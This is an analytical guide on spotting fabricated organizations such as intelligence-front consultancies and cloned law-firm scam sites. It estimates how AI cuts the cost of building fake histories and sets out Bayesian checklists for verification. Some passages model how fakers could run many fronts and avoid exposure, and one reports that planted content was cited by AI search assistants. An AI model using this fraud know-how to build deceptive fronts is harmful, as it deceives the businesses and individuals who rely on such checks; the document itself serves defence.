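
The people who built the consultancies were careless. They left roofing services on a think tank's home page and forgot to replace the placeholder name John Doe. Carelessness makes a front easier to find, so careless ones are probably overrepresented among the known cases.

An example with made-up numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 100 fronts, 80 careless and 20 careful, and investigators expose half of the careless ones but only one of the careful ones. The public then knows of 41 fronts, 40 of them careless. Of the 59 still hidden, 19 are careful, nearly a third. Anyone who studied only the known cases would conclude that careful fronts hardly exist and that simple checks catch almost everything.

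There is some sign of this in the sources. The Five Eyes agencies, which presumably see more cases than they publish, describe the cover companies as "often legitimate-looking". Most of the public examples are much cruder.

Each way of finding fronts also misses particular kinds. FDD looks for websites that share servers, certificates or wording, and it traced three of the four consultancy groups that way once it had a first lead. This method would find little on a single firm with its own server and original text. Complaints from targets bring in other cases, but only if the targets noticed something wrong. Some may guess the truth and keep quiet, because people who took part have faced criminal charges or lost their jobs and security clearances, according to the Five Eyes bulletin.

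Dickson Yeo's fake consultancy shows how much a front can collect before the public hears of it. Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, used it to gather more than 400 résumés in 2018. FDD says that over 90% came from military and government personnel with security clearances, and that he passed them on to Chinese intelligence. He pleaded guilty in an American court in 2020 and went to prison. Most of the applicants probably thought they had applied for a job and heard nothing back, so they had little reason to contact the FBI.

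Official estimates of how many people were approached are also far larger than the number of named fronts, but they can't be converted into a number of fronts because the approach often came from a single fake profile with no company behind it. According to FDD, German intelligence reported in 2017 that China had used LinkedIn to target at least 10,000 Germans. French intelligence estimated more than 4,000 people were targeted in a 2019 figure, and British intelligence estimated about 20,000 in 2023. The FBI told AP that it believes other websites like the 13 are still operating.

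The known cases can also mislead researchers into seeing a familiar pattern in a badly made but honest website. FDD has good evidence that the firms it named misrepresented themselves, but no court has ruled on whether RiverMerge, Foresight or the four sites from 2026 worked for Chinese intelligence. A checker shouldn't treat every young consultancy with a Singapore address and clumsy English as a front.

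The pager business became public because the devices exploded, on a day its operators chose. The explosions gave reporters a reason to search for old shop listings and forum posts about a battery. If the operators had wanted only to make money or listen to conversations, those pages might still be online, and nobody would have had much reason to look up the company in Hong Kong.

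## What AI makes cheaper and what still takes time

How much AI helps a faker depends on which tasks make up most of the work. The four consultancy websites from the spring of 2026 were at most four months old when researchers publicly described them, and an AI website builder had saved their operators most of the work. Getting the license for the exploding pagers and delivering them took about two and a half years. The same tool would have saved the pager operation far less work, because somebody still had to win over a brand owner, make a device and get it to the buyer.

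### The cost of a past

| Cost | What it covers | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Incorporation, a domain, a website, staff biographies | Nearly all the writing and design, but not fees or identity checks |
| Upkeep per year | New articles and posts, replies to emails, accounts, renewals | Most of the labor, but not the fees |
| Waiting | The years before the record is old enough to use | Nothing |
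| Chance of exposure per year | Complaints from targets, curious researchers, careless mistakes | Could raise or lower it |

If a front costs S to set up and U a year to maintain, a faker who waits T years before using it spends S + U × T. If the chance of exposure is h in each year, the chance that the front lasts long enough to be useful is (1 − h)^T. Each extra year of waiting therefore adds to the faker's spending and to the risk of exposure.

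A language model can write five years of monthly newsletters in a morning, but a web archive will have no copies from before this year. Someone who can't wait years for a real history can buy an old company or domain, or copy a real firm's identity.

AI's effect on the risk of exposure is harder to predict. Checking the site with a language model would probably have caught the "John Doe" that one of the suspected Chinese fronts left on its website. But AI tools leave traces too. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that DoubleVerify, a digital media security firm, found more than 200 websites run by one group that had left its AI prompts in the sites' code. Those sites existed to collect advertising money, so they hardly needed a convincing history. A faker who uses a commercial AI service also has an account with a company that may be looking for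 misuse, as OpenAI was in the case of Nimbus Hub. Providers can't monitor open models that people run on their own computers.

### Ten fronts for the price of one

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a front used to cost $20,000 to set up and $10,000 a year to maintain, and that AI cuts these costs to $2,000 and $1,000. Five years of history then costs $7,000 instead of $70,000, so a faker can run ten fronts for what one used to cost.

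Suppose also that each front has a 10% chance of exposure every year. A single front then has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of lasting five years. If ten fronts have nothing in common, about six of them will last on average, and the chance of losing all ten is about 1 in 7,500. Someone with ten fronts can also age a water-policy institute, a shipping consultancy and eight others from 2026, then pick whichever suits the target in 2031, whereas someone with one front has to decide at the start what it should pretend to be.

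This assumes that exposing one front reveals nothing about the others, but an operator tends to reuse details such as a phone number, a server or a page layout. Each front in the example has a 41% chance of being exposed over the five years. If c is the chance that exposing a front also reveals the whole group, the chance that the group escapes is about (1 − 0.41c)^10.

| Chance that exposing one front reveals the rest | Chance that at least one of the ten lasts five years |
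|---|---|
| 0% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 0.5% |

The single front had a 59% chance of surviving. If exposing one front leads investigators to the others more than about one time in eight, ten fronts are less likely than one to leave the faker with anything.

The example overstates AI's savings, because a tenfold saving on everything ignores registration fees and the real people whom some registries now require. One verified person could be the director of ten British companies, but the register would then connect all ten. The 10% annual risk might well be too high for careful operators. Whatever the exact figures, cheaper upkeep lets an operator afford more fronts, and each extra front gives somebody another chance to find what they share.

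### The cloned law firms

The operators of one large network tried hard to keep its sites from sharing anything. A major law firm had found several websites using its name, branding and staff's identities. The security company Sygnia investigated and linked them to more than 150 domains, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Sygnia uncovers global law firm recovery scam network* (2026). The sites offered to recover money that visitors had lost in earlier frauds. In August 2025, IC3, the FBI's internet-crime center, had warned about fictitious law firms that targeted the same kind of victim.

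Each site had its own security certificate. The operators used several registrars and hosting companies, and put many of the sites behind Cloudflare, a service that can hide where a site's server is. Most of the sites had different visitor-tracking codes. Images and wording varied too, and some pages were in Chinese, Portuguese or Romanian. A checker would have found little by looking for a shared certificate or a private server, which is how researchers linked the sites in RiverMerge's network.

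Sygnia still found links between the sites in their page structure, fragments of text and contact details. Its researchers also found more sites by searching for logos from the ones they knew about, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Expose Network of 150 Cloned Law Firm Websites*. One phone number had appeared over eight years in a car-auction scam, a cryptocurrency project and then the fake law firms. Phone numbers change hands, so Sygnia treated this as an indication, not proof, that the same people were behind all three.

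Barnett (2025), who writes about brand protection, describes a smaller case in which at least four fake law firms listed the same phone number. A simple web search for the number found another site, which imitated a real firm with almost the same web address. He notes that similar page designs might mean only that the scammers used the same template, but a shared phone number would be strong evidence of a common operator if they actually took calls on it.

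It is less clear what AI contributed to the network Sygnia reported. SecurityWeek calls the campaign AI-powered but quotes only general evidence. Amir Sadon, Sygnia's director of incident-response research, told SecurityWeek that AI and automation make such sites quick to produce. Sygnia also reported that business impersonation had risen by 148% in a year and linked the rise to AI, though cloning websites cheaply doesn't require a language model.

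Most of the sites had one well-designed main page and at most one or two others, such as a contact page, and some had menus that didn't work. AI could have filled in the missing pages for almost nothing, so the operators had probably decided they didn't need them. They moved visitors to WhatsApp or the telephone as soon as they could. SecurityWeek recommends checking how deep a site goes, which is sensible for now, but operators can cheaply add pages if thin sites start to put victims off.

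Cloning also let the operators skip the time it takes to build a track record. A visitor who looked up the law firm would have found a real practice with real lawyers, and could have discovered the clone only by calling the firm on a number from an independent source. Sygnia's count of 150 domains includes only the sites it could link to each other, so it would leave out any site that shared nothing with the others.

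### Why newcomers pay dues

Checkers distrust new organizations partly because a new name may belong to someone who has just abandoned a bad one. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out what happens when anybody can do this free of charge. In their model, a large number of players meet in random pairs, round after round, and each player chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. A player's points depend on both choices:

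| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

In each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see the whole history of a name, but not which names a player used before.

With permanent names, players can keep each other honest by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round. This stops working when names are free, because a cheat can collect 2 points instead of 1, then take a new name and look like any other newcomer. Veterans respond by making newcomers cooperate with them, while they themselves may cheat the newcomers at least some of the time. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. A newcomer who accepts this treatment for one round becomes a veteran.

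Dues lower the average score per round from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. If a tenth leave, the average is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Veterans have to be so much better off than newcomers that nobody wants to cheat and start again under a new name, and the least wasteful way to achieve this is to take points from newcomers and give them to veterans. Some distrust of honest newcomers is therefore unavoidable as long as people can easily take new names.

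Names are already free in this model, so AI doesn't change its conclusion. AI brings real companies closer to that condition. But the model differs from the problem of fake organizations in two ways that matter to a checker. First, a newcomer in the model earns trust by behaving well at its own expense, while a company that has filed dormant accounts for five years has only waited. Second, each player in the model uses one name at a time, while someone who can maintain companies cheaply can build up ten names at once.

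Friedman and Resnick also considered charging for new names, and the problem they found applies to minimum-age rules too. In their example, some players are rich and care only a hundredth as much about money as the poor do. Cheating gains one point, so a fee must hurt a rich player by at least one point to stop him from cheating and returning under a new name. The same fee hurts a poor player by at least 100 points. With a tenth of the players leaving in each round, she can expect to play about ten rounds and earn about ten points, so she stays out. A three-year rule similarly shuts out an honest startup but barely affects someone who already owns a few old companies.

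They preferred a system in which an intermediary gives each person only one permanent identifier for each community. The intermediary could certify the identifier without learning what it is, much as someone could sign a letter without reading it by signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Britain's identity checks for directors lack that privacy but also tie names to a limited supply of people. If ten fronts need ten different people, AI doesn't provide them, so the faker has to recruit them or rent their identities, as the North Korean schemes did, and each of them might talk.

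### How a good name gets sold

Players in Friedman and Resnick's model can drop their names but can't sell them. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modeled a market where firms can. A firm's only asset is its name, which sums up its record, and customers can't see when the name passes to a new owner. Under these conditions there is always an active trade in names, and Tadelis proved that no equilibrium exists in which only good firms buy good names.

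A simplified example with invented figures shows why a secret sale is worth paying for. Suppose half of all firms are good and succeed in 80% of their jobs, while the other half are bad and succeed in 40%. A successful job is worth $1,000 to the customer, and customers pay the average value they expect to get.

| What customers know about the firm | What they pay per job |
|---|---|
| It has a new name | $600 |
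| It has one success, and names are never sold | $667 |
| It has one success, and half of such names have been sold secretly | $633 |
| It has one success, but the name has since been sold | $600 |

One success raises the chance that a firm is good from one half to two thirds, and the price customers will pay rises with it. If customers know that the name has been sold, the old success is no evidence about the new owner, so the price drops back to $600 and nobody would pay for the name. If the sale stays secret, the new owner can charge more from the first day. Even customers who know that such sales happen will pay something extra, as long as some old names still belong to the people who earned them. The seller of a name can charge the buyer for that extra income.

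Good firms can't simply outbid bad ones for a good name. If they did, customers would trust the name even more, which would make it more attractive to bad firms. A good firm can also build a reputation by doing its job well, whereas a bad firm would probably fail and so has more reason to buy one. In a related model, *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) finds that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, so names with the records customers look for sell for more.

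Hidden sales do have a benefit, because an owner close to retirement has little reason to protect his reputation unless he can sell it. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) studies how such a market affects owners' effort over their working lives.

This only works if the sale stays hidden. A checker can uncover it through dated changes of director, an old certificate in another firm's name, or an archived page showing that the web address once belonged to a vet. Once the sale is known, the buyer deserves only as much trust as a new firm. The same reasoning suggests that a British incorporation date is stronger evidence than a Delaware one, because changes of director stay hidden in Delaware.

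AI may make old names more valuable. When a convincing website cost tens of thousands of dollars, an old name was one expense among several. Now it may be a faker's main expense. Somebody could test this guess by comparing the prices of shelf companies over the past few years.

### When a front does real work

A front could also do the work it advertises. An AI system that writes good reports might win real clients, who would pay invoices and give honest references. After five years, the organization would have a genuine track record, even if its staff and purpose were invented. It would earn more than it spent, so its upkeep in the cost model would be negative, and the faker could afford to wait as long as necessary.

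People already offer professional work under other people's names. TBIJ (2025), a British investigative newsroom, found profiles on the freelance platform Fiverr that impersonated real solicitors, including staff at Britain's financial regulator and at a global investment bank. Reporters posing as a client received quotes of £50 to £150 for drafting a non-disclosure agreement. A language model can write one in a minute. If the agreement is usable, the client may post a sincere, positive review of a solicitor who doesn't know the job took place.

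The best-known measure of whether AI can do such work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It uses 240 projects from freelancers and other professionals in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a person more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $630. AI agents received the client's original instructions and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

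In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded in 2.5% of the projects. It would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. The evaluators found that nearly half of the agents' work was poor, more than a third was incomplete and over a sixth had corrupted files. In one typical failure, an agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The best result published by November 2026 was 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. In thirteen months, the best AI models went from failing almost every freelance project to completing about two in five well enough for a client to pay.

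The overall score may understate what AI can do for a fake consultancy. Mazeika and colleagues found that even in 2025, agents did well at writing reports, collecting data from websites and making logos, which make up most of a small policy institute's work. A front can sell reports and turn down jobs such as architectural drawings, and a person can read each report before it goes out.

In other ways the index is easier than running a firm. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client or cooperating with a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The agents didn't have to find customers, collect payment or deal with a complaint. They also received complete instructions, which many real clients can't supply. The evaluators' verdicts also don't show whether anybody would hire the same supplier twice.

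In a separate trial with a higher standard, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own daily work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. The two trials' results are compatible because a client may be content with one acceptable report, while an employer needs someone reliable across many kinds of task.

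Real clients also put the front at risk, since any of them could notice something odd. Suppose it serves 40 clients a year, and one in 100 discovers that the staff don't exist and tells somebody who investigates. The front's chance of lasting five years is then 0.99^200, or 13%. If only one client in 1,000 does so, the chance is 82%. AI impersonation on video calls would bring the chance closer to the higher figure, as would running a business in which clients order online and never expect to meet anyone.

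Even a successful front of this kind has no clients from before it opened. If it opened in 2026, a checker who asks for a client from 2021 should still get no good answer. But by 2031 it would have five years of history that checking couldn't disprove, because the history would be true. The checker would then have to find out who owns the organization and what it wants.

Friedman and Resnick's model is also less reassuring here. Its players always have a reason to protect their names because they don't know when they will leave, but someone who builds a front for a single betrayal does know. In the model, a player who expects ten more rounds can earn about ten points by staying honest, which won't deter him from a betrayal worth fifty. An honest record therefore protects a client buying a $2,000 report better than it protects one about to hand over something irreplaceable.

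A direct test would give an AI system a budget, let it run an organization for several years and then ask checkers to investigate it. Neither the Remote Labor Index nor Epoch AI's trial attempted this. A model released in November 2026 is too new for anyone to have finished a five-year test of it. Researchers could test parts of the process sooner, for example by having experienced checkers compare invented client files with real ones.

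### What AI gives the checker

AI also reduces the work of checking, much of which is tedious comparison that people skip. An AI agent with access to public records could copy every dated claim from an organization's website, staff biographies and press releases. It could then look up the company's filings, the domain's creation date, old certificates and archived pages, and list each claim dated before the first independent record. The veterinary practice behind the invented Calder Fenn Research would appear on that list within minutes. The checker should then open the records behind each conflict, since the agent may have confused two companies with similar names.

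AI helps even more with comparing organizations with each other. A set of 150 websites has 11,175 possible pairs, too many for a person to examine, but software can check them all for shared phone numbers, logos, addresses and page structures. EchoLoc already uses a language model to judge suspicious websites. Copied wording is becoming a weaker clue because AI can reword it, but a reworded page may still list the same five services in the same order, above the same phone number.

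In the earlier example, if better checking doubles the yearly chance of exposure from 10% to 20%, a single front's chance of lasting five years falls from 59% to 33%. For ten fronts with some common traces, if the chance that one exposure reveals the rest also rises from 10% to 50%, the chance that any of them lasts five years falls from 66% to less than 2%. Most of that drop comes from the links between the fronts. To benefit from cheap upkeep, a faker has to keep the fronts separate, and doing that by hand uses up some of the savings.

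False alarms limit what automatic checks can do. Suppose a bank screens 10,000 firms, ten of which are fronts, with a tool that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the honest firms. It will flag about 109 firms, about 100 of them honest. An honest firm may be flagged because it shares a website template, a hosting company or a reassigned phone number with another firm. An AI assistant that reads the open web may also repeat what a front has planted there, so its findings are most useful when they come from registries and archives.

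Fakers can use the same tools before they launch. An AI reviewer could find the roofing company's text on a think tank's home page and suggest a replacement, so future fronts will probably contain fewer such mistakes. But AI can't change an incorporation date or delete a snapshot from somebody else's archive.

Time also helps the checker, because a front started in 2026 for use in 2031 has to pass checks made with the tools of 2031. Mistakes that nobody could find at the start will still be in the archives and certificate logs when better software can compare those records. Similarly, old job advertisements helped researchers connect the Foresight firms.

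## Combining the checks into a decision

Checks on an organization usually produce mixed evidence. A firm may have an old domain, one good reference and no press coverage, and the checker still has to decide whether to take the job or ship the goods. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, is a way to combine such evidence.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 approach in 50 comes from a fabricated organization, and that a genuine firm passes any check 90% of the time and a fabricated one 30% of the time.

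Out of 5,000 approaches, 100 are then fabricated and 4,900 genuine, so the odds of fabrication are 100 to 4,900, or 1:49. After one check, 30 fabricated firms and 4,410 genuine ones have passed. For a firm that passed, the odds are therefore 30 to 4,410, or 1:147. Multiplication gives the same answer without any counting:

odds after the check = odds before it × (chance of this result for a fabricated firm ÷ chance of it for a genuine firm)

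This is the odds form of Bayes' rule. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third, and a failure multiplies them by 0.7 ÷ 0.1, or 7. If the checks are independent, four passes take the odds from 1:49 to 1:3,969.

| Checks failed, out of four | Genuine firms | Fabricated firms | Odds of fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,215 | 1 | 1:3,969 |
| One | 1,429 | 8 | 1:189 |
| Two | 238 | 26 | 1:9 |
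| Three | 18 | 41 | 7:3 |
| Four | Fewer than 1 | 24 | 49:1 |

People often forget the starting odds when they judge evidence. Stating a problem as counts of cases, as in the table, often helps, though *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) cautions that the improvement is neither universal nor complete.

A firm that fails one check and passes three is less likely to be fabricated than a firm nobody has checked, because the three passes outweigh the failure. But real checks differ in weight, so merely counting passes and failures can mislead. In the Calder Fenn Research example, somebody impersonated a well-known economist on a video call. If that happened with 20% of fabricated firms and one genuine firm in 10,000, it would multiply the odds of fabrication by 2,000, raising them from 1:3,969 after four passes to about 1:2.

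The starting odds that an organization is fake also depend on how it makes contact. An unexpected offer of good money for reports on government policy might deserve odds of 1:4 instead of 1:49, and passing four checks would then lower them to 1:324. Checks also become less useful as fakers get better at passing them. If AI raised a fabricated firm's pass rate from 30% to 60%, passing four checks would lower the odds from 1:49 to only about 1:248. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the time on checks that AI can't help a faker pass.

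### When four passes count as one

Suppose a faker buys the domain of a defunct policy institute. The checker finds an old creation date, old certificates, snapshots of policy papers and links from university websites. Buying the domain is enough to produce all four results, so they count as one pass, and the odds are 1:147 instead of 1:3,969.

Ludwig Wittgenstein described a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the newspaper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites this example and adds a milder case. Two newspapers that both relied on one news-agency report would give the man slightly more evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but less than two newspapers that had done their own reporting.

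*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a formula for such in-between cases. If k sources have errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the sources count as k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Four sources count as four if ρ is 0, 1.6 if it is 0.5 and one if it is 1. With 1.6 passes, the odds in the example would be about 1:284. The formula assumes numerical estimates with bell-shaped errors, so it is only a rough guide to checks that a firm passes or fails. A checker also can't measure ρ for a domain and a press article. In practice, the simplest approach is to count signals as one if they clearly share an origin and to give a little extra credit if they overlap only in part.

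Counting each source once is cautious, but it can throw away real evidence. Shao and colleagues gave four AI models puzzles in which two sources each made three reports, and told the models to count each source once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly. When the reports had erred independently, following it made their answers worse, and they were typically about 21 percentage points from the correct probability.

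People tend to make the opposite mistake and ignore overlap in their evidence. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments that scored participants from 0, for fully allowing for overlapping information, to 1, for ignoring the overlap. The median score was 0.68, and higher stakes barely changed it (0.65). When the researchers simplified the problem, the median fell to zero. That suggests it helps to list the evidence briefly, with the origin of each item beside it.

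| Signals that seem separate | Possible shared root | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Old domain, certificates, snapshots and incoming links | One purchase | Search for an earlier owner, and for evidence that doesn't involve the web address |
| Several articles and an AI assistant's summary | One press release | Compare the names, figures and quotations, and find the earliest version |
| Three references who agree | One circle of friends or accomplices | Ask how they know each other, and find a witness outside the circle |
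| Approval by several institutions | One set of documents | Ask each institution what it checked for itself |

For each group, the checker can ask what would remain if one purchase, one release or one friendship had never happened. Without Calder Fenn's own publicity and the planted magazine profile, none of its eleven press mentions would remain.

Answers from several AI assistants often come from the same source too. *GEOHunter* (2026) traced a paid promotion network and found that all nine assistants tested cited the network's articles. In an experiment in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), eight of ten AI search services cited a made-up concept within seven days. The checker may also have read the same pages as the assistant. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI's agreement as independent support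 when both rely on overlapping information, and so counts the overlap twice.

Software can do some of the grouping. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and had AI models judge them. When Phi4 saw only one report from each chain of plain copies, the share of lies it accepted fell from around 60% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. The researchers had no solution for sources that, like a circle of referees, agree on a lie without copying each other.

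Approvals from different institutions may soon be based on the same evidence more often. A European Union proposal would let companies submit their qualification documents once and reuse them with public buyers across the EU, according to Mondaq's *The EU’s Proposed Public Procurement Act*. That would spare honest firms much paperwork, but if ten public buyers accepted a firm based on the same file, a checker should count their approvals as one.

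### What strictness costs honest firms

With the figures above, a genuine firm has a 66% chance (0.9^4) of passing all four checks. Rejecting every firm that fails even one check would therefore turn away about 34% of genuine firms.

Allowing one failure would admit 1,429 more of the 4,900 genuine firms, along with about eight more fabricated ones. The strict rule is better only if trusting a fabricated firm does more than 189 times as much harm as rejecting a genuine one. For a seller who earns $500 from a typical new customer, the possible loss would have to exceed $94,500. The strict rule is therefore justified for radioactive material but not for a $20,000 shipment.

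Failed checks can share a cause, just as passed checks can. Suppose an honest firm has a new domain, no old snapshots and no press coverage, but its one client confirms the work. If the checker treats the three failures as independent, the odds of fabrication are 7:3, or 70%. But all three happened because the firm is new. Counting them as one failure gives odds of 1:21, or less than 5%. If the firm said from the start that it was new, none of the three counts as a failure.

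An old firm can easily look young to a checker who looks up only one business number. Vik (2024) wrote in *Failed validation for my company* that Microsoft's code-signing service had rejected his company more than once, apparently for being too young. The company was over 15 years old, but a corporate split had given it a new business number a couple of years earlier. Vik was guessing at the reason for the rejections.

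Firms in countries with thin public registers have a similar problem. If only 40% of genuine firms there appear in a searchable register, and 30% of fabricated ones do, a missing entry multiplies the odds that a firm is fabricated by 0.7 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.2, so it is hardly evidence at all. The president of FATF, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, has made the same point about people, saying that most of those whom banks exclude for lack of money or formal documents are not higher risk.

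Some organizations hide information for good reasons. A women's shelter won't publish its address, and a group that helps dissidents may conceal its staff. A front can claim the same reasons, so the claim alone doesn't show that an organization is real. But a real organization can usually let one trusted outsider, such as a funder or lawyer, see what it keeps from the public. The checker can then contact that outsider independently and ask how they know the organization.

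Little of the evidence on newcomers directly concerns minimum-age rules. When Microsoft restricted its signing service in 2025, a developer commenting on IanCS_MSFT's announcement said other certificates cost nearly $400 a year, compared with $120 for Microsoft's. He was objecting to the limit on countries, but an American firm too young to qualify would have faced the same prices. Complaints like his suggest how much exclusion costs a small firm, but not how many firms it affects.

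A laboratory experiment on a related kind of rule gives better evidence. In *Past performance and entry in procurement* (Butler, Carbone and colleagues, 2020), participants played sellers in three auctions. The winner of each auction chose whether to deliver high or low quality, and a new, more efficient seller could join the third. In some versions, a seller who had delivered high quality received a bonus on its next winning bid, so it could bid lower. When newcomers got no bonus, quality rose but fewer of them entered. Giving newcomers a starting bonus too could raise both quality and entry, at little or no extra cost to the buyer.

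None of the sellers in the experiment was an impostor, and a bonus for newcomers would help a fabricated firm as much as an honest one. But the result supports treating a missing record differently from a bad one. The same procurement proposal, which EU lawmakers are considering, would be a step in that direction. Public buyers could not demand turnover of more than half a contract's estimated value. They could require earlier public-sector work only if the contract's complexity justified it, according to Mondaq's *New EU Public Procurement Regulation Replaces 2014 Directives* (2026).

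### Choices when the past is inconclusive

After these checks, the odds that the firm is real may still not justify either trusting or refusing it. The checker can then look for new evidence or limit the damage the firm could do if it turns out to be fabricated.

| Choice | What it costs | When it is worth it |
|---|---|---|
| Question a witness the checker picked | An hour or two, sometimes with no reply | Almost always |
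| Confirm documents with the authority that issued them | A call or a search, occasionally a fee | Whenever the firm relies on a license, degree or registration |
| Visit, or send a trusted local person | Travel or a fee, and several days | Large contracts, credit and dangerous goods |
| Start with a small commitment | Slower business, and the first payment if the firm is fabricated | Dealings where the checker can stop or recover losses |
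| Delay | A missed opportunity, and perhaps an honest partner | When new evidence is on its way |
| Require a guarantor who is accountable | A fee, and the loss of honest firms that nobody will back | Losses too large for the checker to bear |

When the risk is financial, comparing the expected loss with the cost of a further check shows whether the check is worthwhile. At odds of 1:147, the expected loss from a firm that could steal $100,000 is about $676, so a $1,500 visit costs more than it could save on average. If the firm could steal $1 million, the expected loss is about $6,800 and the visit may be worth it. This reasoning works badly for harm that money can't repair, such as the exposure of a confidential source.

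The authority that issued a document can often confirm directly whether it is genuine. FATF describes how Sweden's Migration Agency confirms asylum seekers' identities to banks online. The bank doesn't have to judge an unfamiliar document, and an honest applicant with few papers can still open an account. The same method works for checking a company's license.

Small commitments are a form of graduated trust, in which an organization gets more only as evidence builds up. FATF gives the example of Singapore, where people with a higher risk of money laundering, such as those convicted of serious financial crimes, can get limited bank accounts with closer monitoring. Microsoft's signing service limits the damage a bad customer can do by issuing certificates that last only 72 hours, and Microsoft monitors for suspicious use and can suspend an account (annilayan, 2026, *Simplifying Code Signing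 for Windows Apps*). Limits also disadvantage honest customers, however. CGAP's *revised fatf guidance on inclusion finalized* warns that restrictive tiers may give people access to a bank but leave them with poorer service.

The suspected Chinese recruiters also started small, with a paid trial report on a harmless subject. A recruit who felt safer after each payment was extending trust step by step without any new evidence about who was paying. The checker should therefore decide at the start what never to give the organization, and look for new evidence before each larger step.

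Delaying the decision is useful if specific evidence is due to arrive, such as a reply from a former client or a company's first accounts. Otherwise, delay mostly hurts an honest firm, which has wages to pay, while a front can wait at little expense. But a deadline that matters only to the other side is a poor reason to skip a check.

A guarantor is useful only if they would lose something by being wrong. For some website certificates, the issuer can rely on a letter from a lawyer who represents the applicant. The CA/Browser Forum requires the issuer to contact the authority that licenses the lawyer, then confirm the letter using the contact details that authority lists. The letter may include the usual disclaimers, as long as they leave the lawyer with some substantial financial, professional or reputational risk. Someone who writes a friendly reference letter takes no such risk. The lawyer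 can still be fooled, and harm to the lawyer's reputation doesn't repay the buyer, so a buyer making a large payment needs a guarantor who will cover the loss, such as a bank.

### With ten minutes

This procedure suits someone who has received an unexpected offer and has only a phone and a search engine.

1. Write down what the organization wants and the worst that could happen if it is fabricated (one minute). If it wants confidential information, an advance payment or copies of identity documents, the answer for now is no.
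2. Search for the organization's name and phone number, adding words such as "fake" and "front" to the name (two minutes).
3. Compare its oldest claim with the company register and the domain's creation date (two minutes).
4. Open one archived copy of its home page from the years it claims (two minutes).
5. Find one outside person or employer that it names, and contact them using details from somewhere else (three minutes).

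The rule is to stop and decline as soon as one finding shows a false identity, such as a charity number that belongs to another charity. A gap, such as a missing snapshot, is only a reason to ask a question. If the person finds nothing wrong in the ten minutes, they can continue, but they shouldn't count the lack of a reply from the outside contact as a pass, and they should risk only what they could bear to lose until the contact replies.

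The fourth step would raise doubts about Calder Fenn Research, because the 2018 home page shows a vet's surgery hours. The person could then ask the institute for its old web address and wait for an answer before doing anything more.

### With two weeks

An institution has time to find witnesses and can divide the work. But some of its staff want the deal to go through, so it should set its standards before anyone sees the results.

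1. **Day 1.** Write down the largest possible loss, which findings would mean refusal and who will decide. The person who decides should not be the one who brought in the organization.
2. **Days 1 to 3.** List the organization's dated claims and look for an independent date for each. Note separately what it openly says is new.
3. **Day 4.** Group the evidence by root and count each root once. Do the same with the failures.
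4. **Days 4 to 8.** Question at least two witnesses whom the institution chose and who don't depend on each other. Confirm licenses and other key documents with whoever issued them.
5. **Days 6 to 10.** If the stakes justify it, visit without letting the organization choose the day, or send a trusted local person. Ask the neighbors or the building's owner as well as the staff.
6. **Days 10 to 12.** Put any contradictions to the organization and check its explanation with someone else.
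7. **Days 13 and 14.** Accept, accept with limits, require a guarantor or refuse, and record the reasons.

The institution can stop early and refuse if it confirms a forged document or a stolen identity. It can stop early and accept if no contradiction remains and two separate roots, at least one of them a witness or a visit, support the part of the past that matters. For a very large or irreversible risk, it should finish every step anyway. An honest newcomer with no past to confirm can still get a limited start or find a guarantor.

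On day 14, the institution should decide on the evidence it has, unless a particular answer from an outsider is due within days. Asking the applicant for more papers adds no new independent source, and the invented firm at the Alamo passed that kind of test.
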